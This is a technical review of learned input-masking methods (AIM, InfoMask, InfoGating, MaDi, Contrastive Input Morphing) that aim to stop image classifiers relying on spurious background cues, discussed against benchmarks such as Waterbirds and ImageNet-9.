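# Learned input masks as a defence against shortcut learning

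## Shortcuts, input masks and how robustness is measured

Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on cues that predict the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In image classification, the cue is often the background. Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of the birds in its training data appear against the matching background, such as ducks on lakes and woodpeckers in forests. The classifier can label nearly all of these photographs correctly just by recognising water. Learned input masks are one defence. A second network processes each photograph first and suppresses the pixels that should not affect the classification, so the classifier has to rely on the rest.

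The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of the photographs in CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which covers 200 species and includes pixel-level outlines of the birds) and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training on this data, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

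The failure barely affects average accuracy because it occurs on rare pictures. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training proportions, and waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training set. A model that gets 40% of them wrong therefore loses less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

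$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss. The formula does not require the classifier to use the bird. A rule that predicts the label from the background is right for 95% of the training pictures, and a large network can memorise the rest. The ResNet-50 seems to have done roughly this. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but still failed on new pictures like those exceptions.

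*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, collects several explanations for why a network relies on the background even when the bird is visible and predicts the label better. ERM tends to pick up whichever correlation is easier to learn, and a stretch of blue water is presumably easier than the shape of a bill. It also tends to rely on the background when the bird's features are noisier. But the survey adds that models sometimes learn the shortcut even when it isn't inherently easier, so simplicity can't be the only explanation.

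A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation changes. A *spurious feature*, such as the lake, correlates with the label in training without determining it. A *core feature*, such as the bird, determines the label. Which features are core depends on the task. As the survey points out, someone classifying pictures by habitat would count the background as relevant and the bird as the distraction. What a mask should remove therefore can't be determined from the pixels alone, and any method that learns masks needs another source for that information.

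### The selector and the predictor

A mask is an array of weights, one per pixel or per patch of pixels. Methods that learn masks have two parts. The *selector* takes the image and produces the mask, and the *predictor* classifies what the mask lets through. In the simplest form the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel:

$$m = s_\phi(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(m \odot x)$$

where $s_\phi$ is the selector, $f_\theta$ the predictor and $\odot$ elementwise multiplication. Asgari Taghanaki, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Representation Learning via Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, use this form. Their selector gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, which makes the mask *soft*: a pixel with weight 0.3 reaches the predictor dimmed. A *hard* mask has only zeros and ones. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object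 Representations*, use hard masks over patches, and their predictor computes only with the patches marked 1.

One reason to split the job between a selector and a predictor is that context may well help a network locate the bird, even though it interferes with naming the bird. The selector can therefore use the whole image, while the predictor gets only the selected region.

The predictor minimises the usual classification loss on masked images. The selector is harder to train because it needs a *relevance signal*, something that separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. This signal may be the task loss, so that the selector learns to keep the pixels that let the predictor classify well. It may come from comparing images, on the idea that features shared within a class but not with other classes are likely to matter. It may come from an adversary, an additional objective that rewards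 the selector for masking the features a classifier can use most easily. It may also come from outside annotation. For example, *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) trains a segmentation network on the bird outlines supplied with CUB and uses its output as the mask.

Outlines deserve more trust than the task loss because they record a human judgement about what counts as the object, but they are expensive to collect. The task loss needs no extra annotation, but minimising it led the ordinary classifier to rely on the lake.

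### The benchmarks

The tests of these methods all use training data in which the label correlates with the context. The experimenters weaken, remove or reverse that correlation at test time, and the drop in accuracy indicates how far the model depended on it. The tests differ in how strong the training correlation is, how the images were produced, and which metric the experimenters report.

**Colored MNIST** is the smallest benchmark. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues train a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. In training, nearly all the low digits are on blue and nearly all the high digits are on yellow. The colours are switched for 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the digits, depending on the setting. At test time, every low digit is on yellow and every high digit is on blue. The metric is test accuracy. A classifier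 that used only colour would score zero, and random guessing would score 50%, so a result below chance indicates that the network relies on colour.

Sagawa and colleagues measure robustness on **Waterbirds** by *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the model is least accurate on. Their test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water, since otherwise it would contain too few birds on the less common background for their type to measure accuracy on them. They split the validation set evenly too, but warn that this isn't typical. In a real project, the validation data would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

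Researchers don't all define the metric the same way. In their 2025 paper, Aniraj and colleagues choose the hardest group in advance, based on how often each combination occurs in training. On Waterbirds, this selects cases such as waterbirds on land. The rarest group is usually also the worst one. When it isn't, their definition gives a higher number than the worst group's score, so small differences between papers may mean very little.

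Besides the standard version, with its 95% correlation, there is a 100% version in which every training bird stands on the matching background. The extra five points matter because the 56 waterbirds on land in the standard training set provide some evidence against the background rule. Without such examples, "waterbird" and "water" fit the labels equally well, and minimising the loss cannot distinguish them. Any preference for the bird must then come from the design of the method or from outside the training set.

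Two further tests keep all 200 species as labels. For **Waterbird200**, the training data is ordinary CUB, 5,994 unaltered photographs, and the test set has CUB birds pasted onto Places scenes. Any correlation the model has absorbed is therefore a natural one, between a species and its habitat. Experimenters compare accuracy over the 200 species on this test set with accuracy on normal CUB test photographs. Models that score almost the same on the normal photographs can differ much more on the pasted backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues (2023) trained an unmasked baseline, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), in two ways. With only the final classification layer trained, it scored 89.2% on CUB and 76.6% on the pasted backgrounds. With every layer trained, it scored 89.4% and 68.4%.

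Some of the drop from CUB to Waterbird200 may, however, come from the image editing rather than the habitats. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that are absent from the unedited photographs the network was trained on.

**TravelingBirds**, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), pastes birds onto new backgrounds in training as well as at test time. Each species gets its own randomly chosen category of scene, so all the robins might appear against the sky, and the experimenters shuffle the assignment at test time. Koh and colleagues describe this as more adversarial than Waterbirds, which has two classes and two kinds of background and leaves many test birds on the kind of background their class usually had in training. Their standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test pictures on ordinary CUB, and 62.7% when they trained and tested it on TravelingBirds.

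**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Unlike in Waterbirds, the pictures are not composites and the spurious feature is not the background. The metric is again worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, a wider gap than on Waterbirds.

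The **MetaShift** task is to distinguish cats from dogs. In the version that Aniraj and colleagues use in 2025, the training cats are mostly indoors and the training dogs mostly outdoors, while all the test pictures show indoor scenes. Indoor dogs are the hard group. The ERM baseline they quote reached 72.9% on average and 62.1% on the worst group. These two figures are closer than on CelebA or Waterbirds partly because the test set has no outdoor dogs, which would be easy to classify and would raise the average.

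The **ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge** moves to a broader range of objects. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs, into nine coarse classes such as dog, insect, vehicle and musical instrument. They then separated objects from backgrounds and recombined them. In the *Mixed-Same* set, each object stands on a background taken from another picture of its own class. In *Mixed-Rand*, the background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class and carries no information about the label. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy:

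$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both sets consist of pasted pictures, so the traces of pasting affect both terms and should largely cancel. Waterbird200 lacks this control. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same two sets and makes the comparison stricter by pairing images across them that contain the same object in the same place, so that only the background differs.

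Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the nine classes, and its accuracy was 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. This 14.3-point gap is the usual baseline for the methods below. However, a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points without any defence against shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the finer labels or the greater number of pictures explained the difference, found no evidence for either, and left the question open. A masking method that starts from a network trained on all of ImageNet therefore begins with a much smaller gap, so its result isn't comparable with the 14.3-point baseline.

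The gap can also shrink because accuracy falls on matching backgrounds. The network trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Compared with the other ResNet-50, it gained 0.7 points on random backgrounds and lost 7.6 on matching ones, so nearly all of the reduction in the gap comes from doing worse when the background helps. This could be called independence from the background, though it is hardly what a user would want. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

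### What every mask assumes

A mask can only keep, dim or drop each pixel, so it can't preserve a shape while discarding its colour. All of these methods therefore assume that core and spurious features occupy different pixels. The *Inference Dynamics* paper states this assumption explicitly for ImageNet-9, where $m_{\text{fg}}$ is the mask of the foreground object and the background cue occupies the rest of the image, $1 - m_{\text{fg}}$.

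In most of the benchmarks, every image has a mask that separates the object from the shortcut by construction. Waterbirds, Waterbird200, TravelingBirds and the two mixed sets of ImageNet-9 were made by cutting objects out along masks and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so the selector only has to recover those masks. Colored MNIST separates the digit from its coloured background just as cleanly. The MetaShift photographs probably come close, since a sofa and a cat don't often share pixels.

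Masks suit CelebA poorly. A network trained to predict hair colour can infer gender from the length and cut of the hair as well as from the face, so covering the face removes only some of the evidence. The same problem arises with any shortcut that lies on the object itself. A mask can easily cover a photographer's signature in the corner of a bird picture, but it can't remove a tint over the whole photograph without also hiding the bird.

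## Masks trained on the classifier's own loss, with a limit on size

The cheapest relevance signal is the classification loss, which needs only the image labels. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, showed that several methods for explaining a network's predictions optimise the same kind of objective. In simplified form, with one mask per image, the selector and the predictor together minimise

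$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(m_i\odot x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda R(m_i)\Big],\qquad m_i=s_\phi(x_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the masked image. The second is a penalty $R$ that grows with how much of the image the mask lets through, such as the fraction of pixels it keeps. The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra classification loss to accept for a smaller mask.

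Without the penalty, the selector can produce a mask of all ones, which turns the system into an ordinary classifier. Senetaire and colleagues observe that selectors sometimes drop pixels anyway, because of how the networks were initialised or side effects of training, but that this happens by chance. They also report that a good value of $\lambda$ is hard to find. Some methods avoid this search by fixing the number of pixels the selector keeps, though someone still has to choose that number.

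Multiplying the masked pixels by zero turns them black, and the outline of a black region can itself reveal the label to the predictor (label leakage). To reduce this, Senetaire and colleagues fill the masked region with several plausible versions of the missing pixels and average the predictions.

### Getting gradients through a hard mask

Soft masks are easy to train because the selector's last layer uses a smooth function to keep each weight between 0 and 1. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter affects the loss, can then run from the predictor through the mask into the selector. A hard mask blocks this path because rounding a score to 0 or 1 is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the mask and the loss unchanged, so the selector gets no gradient.

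One remedy is to draw masks at random and estimate the gradient from the losses they produce. This estimate is correct on average, but Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out that its variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled values. That number rises from 196 for a 14 × 14 mask to 3,136 for a 56 × 56 mask. The alternative is to use a gradient estimate that is biased but less noisy.

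The *straight-through estimator* is the simplest way to do this. It rounds in the forward pass and treats the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the estimator is clearly biased. The estimate has the right sign with a single layer, but this isn't guaranteed with several layers, which most selectors have.

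*Gumbel-softmax* replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation to a random choice. Suppose the selector gives a pixel the score $a$, which means "keep it with probability $\sigma(a)$", where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities of "keep" and "drop", then taking the larger, gives an exact random draw with those probabilities. Jang and colleagues swap "take the larger" for a softmax, which has a gradient. For a choice between two options, their formula reduces to

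$$\tilde m=\sigma\!\left(\frac{a+g_1-g_2}{t}\right)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two noise values and $t$ is a temperature. As $t$ approaches 0, $\tilde m$ approaches a hard 0 or 1.

Lowering the temperature $t$ moves mask values closer to 0 or 1, but fewer pixels then drive the gradient. If a pixel's score plus noise is 1, $\tilde m$ rises from 0.73 at $t=1$ to 0.99995 at $t=0.1$, while its slope with respect to $a$ drops from 0.20 to 0.0005, so the pixel hardly contributes to the gradient. If the sum is 0, the slope rises from 0.25 to 2.5. At low temperatures, the few pixels whose sum is near 0 therefore dominate the gradient, and which pixels these are depends on the noise. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

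This mask is still slightly soft. To get a hard one, they combine the two ideas, rounding $\tilde m$ in the forward pass and using the slope of the unrounded $\tilde m$ in the backward pass. The hard version performed somewhat worse than the smooth one. On a generative model of handwritten digits with 200 binary variables, the loss was 105.0 with the smooth version and 111.5 with the hard one, about the same as the 112.2 from the noisy unbiased estimator. The gap was much smaller when they trained a network to predict the bottom half of a digit from the top half. There the loss was 58.5 with the smooth version and 59.3 with the hard one, both well below the unbiased estimator's 72.0.

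There is no general proof that training with these biased gradients will find a good mask, but it often works. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation in a different field, where the discrete choice is which reaction happens next in a simulation. Verelst and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Dynamic Convolutions*, applied Gumbel-softmax to spatial masks to save computation by skipping unimportant parts of an image. Later work on shortcuts reused their module.

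### Whether the loss can separate the bird from the lake

Consider a task with two equally common classes, in which the background matches the label 95% of the time. A predictor that sees only the background can do no better than give the matching class a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.049+0.150=0.199\text{ nats}$$

If the bird determines the label and the predictor can learn to recognise it, the loss can reach zero with a mask that shows the bird. The classification term is therefore 0.199 nats per picture lower for the bird than for the background (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). In Waterbirds the difference is about 0.17 nats, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one and a land background predicts a landbird with more than 95% certainty.

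The size penalty can reverse this ranking, so a tighter limit on size doesn't always make a mask safer. Suppose the bird fills 20% of the picture, while a strip of water filling 2% is enough to recognise the lake. If $R$ is the fraction of pixels kept, the penalty is $0.18\lambda$ higher for showing the bird than for showing the strip. This outweighs the 0.199 nats once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.1, and the best mask then hides the bird.

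When the shortcut correlates 100% with the label, the classification term can reach zero whichever feature the mask keeps. The outcome then depends on which feature the network learns more easily and which fits in a smaller mask. Neither is related to what the label means, and a lake could easily be easier to learn and fit in a smaller mask.

Even at 95%, the arithmetic only shows which mask has the lower achievable loss, and training may not find that mask. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear classifier trained on data in which a shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and another feature matched it perfectly. On test data with the shortcut reversed, the classifier still scored below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. The paper attributes this to a bias of ordinary training towards the max-margin classifier,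 which leaves the widest gap between the training examples and the decision boundary. Here, that classifier relied on the shortcut for most of the examples and overfitted the exceptions.

The 0.199 nats are therefore a floor only for new pictures. A network that memorises the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, can use the background to bring its training loss close to zero. Masking the bird might not prevent this, since a particular stretch of lake probably identifies a photograph about as well as a particular bird does. Held-out pictures with the same 95% correlation would still reveal the difference between using the background and using the bird, but they wouldn't if the correlation were 100%.

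### AIM

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *AIM* that a network trained on the classification loss, and forced to choose a few regions before classifying, will usually choose the ones whose features generalise best. The argument above gives some support for this at 95% and none at 100%, so most of the case for AIM has to come from its results.

AIM masks feature maps, which are grids of values that the network computes from the image, rather than pixels. Each cell mainly describes one region of the image but can also contain information from its surroundings, so masking the background cells doesn't remove all information about the background. Most of the experiments use ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, as the base network. Its four stages, numbered 0 to 3, produce grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells.

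The base network first processes the whole image without any masking. A second, *top-down* pathway then works back from the coarsest grid towards the finer ones. At each stage $\ell$ on the way, a small convolutional network called a mask estimator takes the stage's feature map $S_\ell$ and gives every cell a score, using both the local features and an average over the whole map. Verelst and Tuytelaars' Gumbel-softmax module converts the scores into a hard mask $B_\ell$. Another branch, $T_\ell$, processes the features themselves, and the mask multiplies the result:

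$$O_\ell=T_\ell(S_\ell)\odot B_\ell$$

AIM enlarges the masked map from the coarser stage to the size of the next grid and adds it to that grid's masked map. The final classifier uses the sum. The version called AIM[2] stops at the 14 × 14 grid, and AIM[1] continues to the 28 × 28 grid.

Each stage also has its own classifier, which takes that stage's masked features as input before they are combined with the others. Training adds up their losses, so each mask estimator gets a direct signal about whether its mask left enough to classify the image. It isn't clear that this helps against shortcuts. When Alshami and colleagues removed the per-stage losses, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% rose in all six ConvNeXt-tiny settings, in one case from 90.1% to 93.2%. On CUB, accuracy mostly fell by a few tenths of a point.

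The limit on size is an *active-area loss*, which compares the fraction $r_\ell$ of cells that the mask keeps with a target $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\sum_\ell \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}^{(\ell)}+6\sum_\ell (r_\ell-\tau)^2$$

The target starts at 100% and falls with each epoch until it reaches 25% or 35%, where it stays. In the paper's example, this process, called annealing, takes 100 of the 200 training epochs. The aim is to let the network adapt gradually instead of discarding most of the features at the start. At the end, a mask 10 percentage points over the target adds 0.06 to the loss, and one 20 points over adds 0.24, slightly more than the bird's whole advantage over the lake in the example above.

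Because the penalty is squared, a mask below the target is penalised as much as one equally far above it. The penalty therefore doesn't reward AIM for keeping only a narrow strip of water, as a plain area penalty could. But when the bird is small, the target forces some background into the mask. If a bird covers 10% of the grid and the target is 35%, the mask can only meet the target by keeping many background cells.

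Alshami and colleagues also tried the more obvious design, in which each stage of the base network masks its features before passing them on, but it worked badly. With masks on three stages and a 25% target, accuracy on CUB was 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.5, against 88.8% for AIM. On Waterbirds-95%, the masks kept 100% of the cells despite the penalty, whereas AIM[1] with the same target kept 17.7%. Perhaps the early stages don't yet contain enough information to locate the bird, and anything they discard is lost to the later ones. The top-down pathway avoids this by choosing regions after the base network has processed the whole image. Without the active-area loss, its masks still kept 71% of the cells, although Alshami and colleagues describe them as naturally sparse.

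### AIM's results

The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent with standard deviations, that Alshami and colleagues report for ConvNeXt-tiny. The Waterbirds rows give worst-group accuracy. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Hard-ImageNet has 15 classes whose objects are often small or off-centre and come with strong background cues.

| Benchmark | Baseline | AIM[1, 25%] | AIM[1, 35%] | AIM[2, 25%] | AIM[2, 35%] |
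|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100% | 39.6 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 4.5 | 77.1 ± 4.4 | 74.0 ± 5.0 | 78.1 ± 2.3 |
| Waterbirds-95% | 81.6 ± 3.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 92.7 ± 1.2 | 92.3 ± 0.6 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 ± 0.8 | 77.1 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 ± 0.1 | 90.5 ± 2.1 | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 90.1 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 0.0 |
| Hard-ImageNet | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 96.8 ± 0.5 | 97.1 ± 0.1 |

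The gains on the bird benchmarks are far larger than the spread between runs. On the two ImageNet subsets, the gains are about one point, and in two ImageNet100 settings the standard deviation is larger than the gain.

The biggest improvement, from 39.6% to 78.1%, is on Waterbirds-100%, where the classification loss doesn't favour the bird over the background. It doesn't carry over to other networks. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy went from 41.3 ± 2.0 to 52.2 ± 9.1 in one version of AIM and to 40.1 ± 2.1 in the other. A ResNet-101 went from 36.5 ± 4.2 to 38.8 ± 1.4 at best. On Waterbirds-95%, where the loss does favour the bird, AIM helped both ResNets by five or six points. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the loss at 100% is the same for bird and background, and the base network's existing biases determine which one it uses.

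TravelingBirds fits this explanation less well. Every training bird stands on the scene assigned to its species, so the loss should again be the same whether the mask keeps the bird or the scene, but AIM raised the ResNet-50 from 50.2% to 65.2% and the ResNet-101 from 19.5% to 45.1%. The paper doesn't test why, but a couple of hundred kinds of scene may be harder to learn than water and land, which would make the bird the easier feature more often.

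The choice of base network also affects comparisons with other methods. With a ResNet-50, AIM reached only 77.3% on Waterbirds-95%, while the paper lists 91.4% for distributionally robust optimisation with the same network. That method trains for the worst group directly and needs to know which group each training picture belongs to. AIM's 92.7% came from a different base network, so it isn't directly comparable with the 91.4%.

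### How the mask size was chosen

AIM uses no group labels in training. According to the paper's hyperparameter list, the validation set is 20% of the training data, and on Waterbirds it would be as skewed as the rest. Waterbirds also comes with a balanced validation split, which the paper describes but doesn't mention using for tuning.

The paper gives no rule for choosing between 25% and 35%, and the better target depends on the dataset. The 25% target is ahead by about six points on TravelingBirds, while 35% is ahead by about four on Waterbirds-100%. The headline figures (78.1%, 92.7% and 77.4%) are each the best of four settings. Choosing a setting in advance could have given 73.6% on Waterbirds-100% or 71.0% on TravelingBirds, which are still big improvements on the baseline. Held-out pictures from Waterbirds-100% couldn't have guided the choice, because a classifier that relies on the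 background would get all of them right.

The active-area target has little effect on accuracy on Waterbirds-95%. When Alshami and colleagues varied it from 10% to 40%, AIM[1]'s worst-group accuracy moved only from 92.2% to 90.7%. In a separate comparison, AIM[1] reached 89.3 ± 2.5% without the active-area loss and 91.3 ± 1.1% with the 25% target. Since the baseline is 81.6%, the limit on size seems to account for about two points of a ten-point gain.

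The other eight points could come from the hard masks, the additional layers, or the Gumbel noise, which randomly removes features during training and might act as a regulariser. Training the same architecture with every mask fixed at 1 would help separate these explanations, but the paper's ablations don't include that experiment.

### Accuracy without localisation

The conjecture behind AIM implies that accuracy rises because the network relies more on the bird. Alshami and colleagues test this with a localisation score called the *energy pointing game*, which is the percentage of a heatmap's total that lies inside the object's outline. The heatmap, usually produced with Grad-CAM, shows which regions influenced a prediction. They use the outlines only for this measurement.

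In many settings the localisation score rises along with accuracy. For example, AIM[2, 25%] raises the score from 74.4 to 85.0 on TravelingBirds. But on Waterbirds-95%, AIM[1, 35%] raises worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7% while the localisation score falls from 68.3 to 63.0. On Waterbirds-100%, the same setting nearly doubles worst-group accuracy but leaves the localisation score at 57.2, the same as the baseline. The most accurate setting on Hard-ImageNet has the lowest localisation score there, 33.2 against a baseline of 36.6.

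The target size affects localisation much more than accuracy. As the target rose from 10% to 40% on Waterbirds-95%, AIM[1]'s localisation score fell from 84.3 to 41.7, but its worst-group accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The squared penalty would account for part of the drop in localisation, since a bigger target leaves more room around the bird. AIM kept most of its robustness even when more than half of its heatmap lay on the background.

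Heatmaps are an imperfect measure, so this doesn't prove that the network ignores the bird. The baseline's score on Waterbirds-95% is 68.3 with Grad-CAM but 31.3 with another method, guided backpropagation. Still, if a rise in the score supports the conjecture, a fall should count against it. AIM evidently makes ConvNeXt-tiny less dependent on the background in these benchmarks, but it is less certain that it does so by finding the bird.

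Some masks may land on the bird only because photographers usually put birds in the middle. Keeping the centre of every picture would then work quite well. Alshami and colleagues tested this on CUB pictures cropped so that the bird was off-centre. AIM[1, 35%] scored 79.3% on these and the baseline 77.0%, and the masks in the published examples still land on the bird when it is at the edge.

### Limiting information instead of area

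An area penalty charges the same for every pixel, whether it shows an eye or an empty patch of sky. An *information bottleneck* charges for what the kept part reveals about the image. Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019), in *InfoMask*, look for an internal representation $Z$ of the image $X$ that maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\alpha\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards information about the label, while the second penalises information about the image, including information irrelevant to the label.

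In the earlier example, with two equally common classes, a representation that records only "waterbird" or "landbird" and one that records only "water" or "land" each carry 0.693 nats about the image. For the bird representation, all of this is information about the label, but with a 95% correlation the background representation carries only 0.495 nats about the label. The bird representation therefore scores better for any value of $\alpha$, and being recognisable from a small strip doesn't reduce the penalty for a lake. At 100% correlation, however, the two representations score the same, so an ideal information bottleneck can't distinguish them either.

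In practice, a network can't compute the mutual information with the image exactly, so InfoMask minimises a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\,\big]$$

For each location, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws $z$ from it. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal. If the distribution is standard normal for every image, the divergence is zero and $z$ carries no information. Each location whose distribution differs from a standard normal adds to the penalty, so a large area still tends to be penalised more than a small one. InfoMask then produces the mask by passing $z$ through a sigmoid and setting everything below a threshold to zero.

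The InfoMask experiments tested localisation, not robustness. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained the network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared its masks with boxes drawn around the diseased areas. On average, 44% of the predicted area fell inside the box, compared with 34% for the next best method and 11% for a version with an ordinary area penalty. However, the masks missed most of the disease, with a false negative rate of 0.80. Training used only image labels, but the researchers chose the threshold and final checkpoint by localisation on the validation set, which requires location annotations.

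Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, limit information at the pixels. Their method, InfoGating, mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$ according to a soft mask:

$$x'=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\epsilon$$

Without the noise, a selector could produce a soft mask that dims every pixel to 1% of its brightness. The mask would have almost no area, but the predictor could multiply the values by 100 and recover the image. When noise replaces the missing brightness, a pixel with a weight of 0.01 is practically unreadable. The sum of the mask weights then roughly tracks how much information gets through, so InfoGating can use it as its penalty.

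### Reward in place of labels

The same objective works without labels if another loss measures success at the task. Tomar and colleagues applied InfoGating to Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward of each action, and replaced the classification loss with the error of that estimate. They trained a simulated running robot on recorded images with unrelated videos playing in the background, and tested it without the videos. InfoGating raised the average return from 12.9 to 40.2. Nearly all of the gain came from the easy and medium levels of distraction. At the hard level, the return rose from 3.4 to 5.3.

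The penalty was necessary here. In related experiments, where the network learned to predict actions instead of rewards, Tomar and colleagues found that with a very small $\lambda$ the mask kept everything and performance fell to that of the unmasked method. With a very large $\lambda$, the mask removed the robot as well.

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) left the penalty out of *MaDi*, which places a small selector with three convolutional layers in front of a reinforcement-learning agent. The selector is trained on the loss of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. They used a soft mask because they found hard masks more difficult to train. They trained the agent on six simulated control tasks with a clean background and tested it with videos playing behind the robot. MaDi's average return on the harder set of videos was 664, compared with 481 for SVEA, the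 same method without a mask.

Both methods augment the training data by blending frames with random photographs at half strength, so the background of a given moment looks different each time the agent revisits it, while the reward stays the same. When Grooten and colleagues removed the augmentation, the agent's average return was 183 with the mask and 175 without it.

That comparison fits the argument about the 100% correlation. When the background never changes independently of the task, the critic's loss does little to make the selector dim it. With random photographs in the background, predictions of reward improve when the selector suppresses whatever keeps changing. The critic's loss can then teach the selector which pixels to keep, but only because the experimenters had already decided to vary the background without changing the reward.

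## Masks trained by comparing images: Contrastive Input Morphing

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues presented Contrastive Input Morphing (CIM) in 2021. It learns which parts of an image are relevant by comparing the image with another of the same class and one of a different class. CIM needs only the training images and their class labels, whereas MaDi depends on experimenters to vary the background.

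### How CIM trains the mask

CIM's selector is a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into a smaller representation and then expands it. It outputs a soft mask with one weight per pixel, and each weight multiplies all of that pixel's colour channels. The predictor is usually a ResNet-50.

For each training image $x$, called the anchor, CIM draws one random image $x_+$ from the same class and one random image $x_-$ from a different class. These two images stay unmasked. The *triplet loss* compares the masked anchor with both of them. The paper prints it as

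$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\text{MS}(m\odot x,\;x_+)-\text{MS}(m\odot x,\;x_-)$$

where MS is multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), a score for how alike two images look. The selector and the predictor then train together on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIM}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss on the masked image. There is no penalty on the size of the mask.

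MS-SSIM compares small windows at the same position in two images $u$ and $v$. For each pair of windows, it uses the mean brightness $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ to calculate three quantities:

$$\text{luminance}=\frac{2\mu_u\mu_v}{\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2},\qquad \text{contrast}=\frac{2\sigma_u\sigma_v}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2},\qquad \text{structure}=\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_u\sigma_v}$$

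Luminance and contrast equal 1 when the two windows have the same mean and the same spread. Structure is the correlation between the pixel values, so it is high when light and dark fall in the same places. MS-SSIM repeats the contrast and structure comparisons at $M$ scales, from fine to coarse, and multiplies the results. It includes luminance only at the coarsest scale:

$$\text{MS}(u,v)=l_M\prod_{j=1}^{M}c_j\,s_j$$

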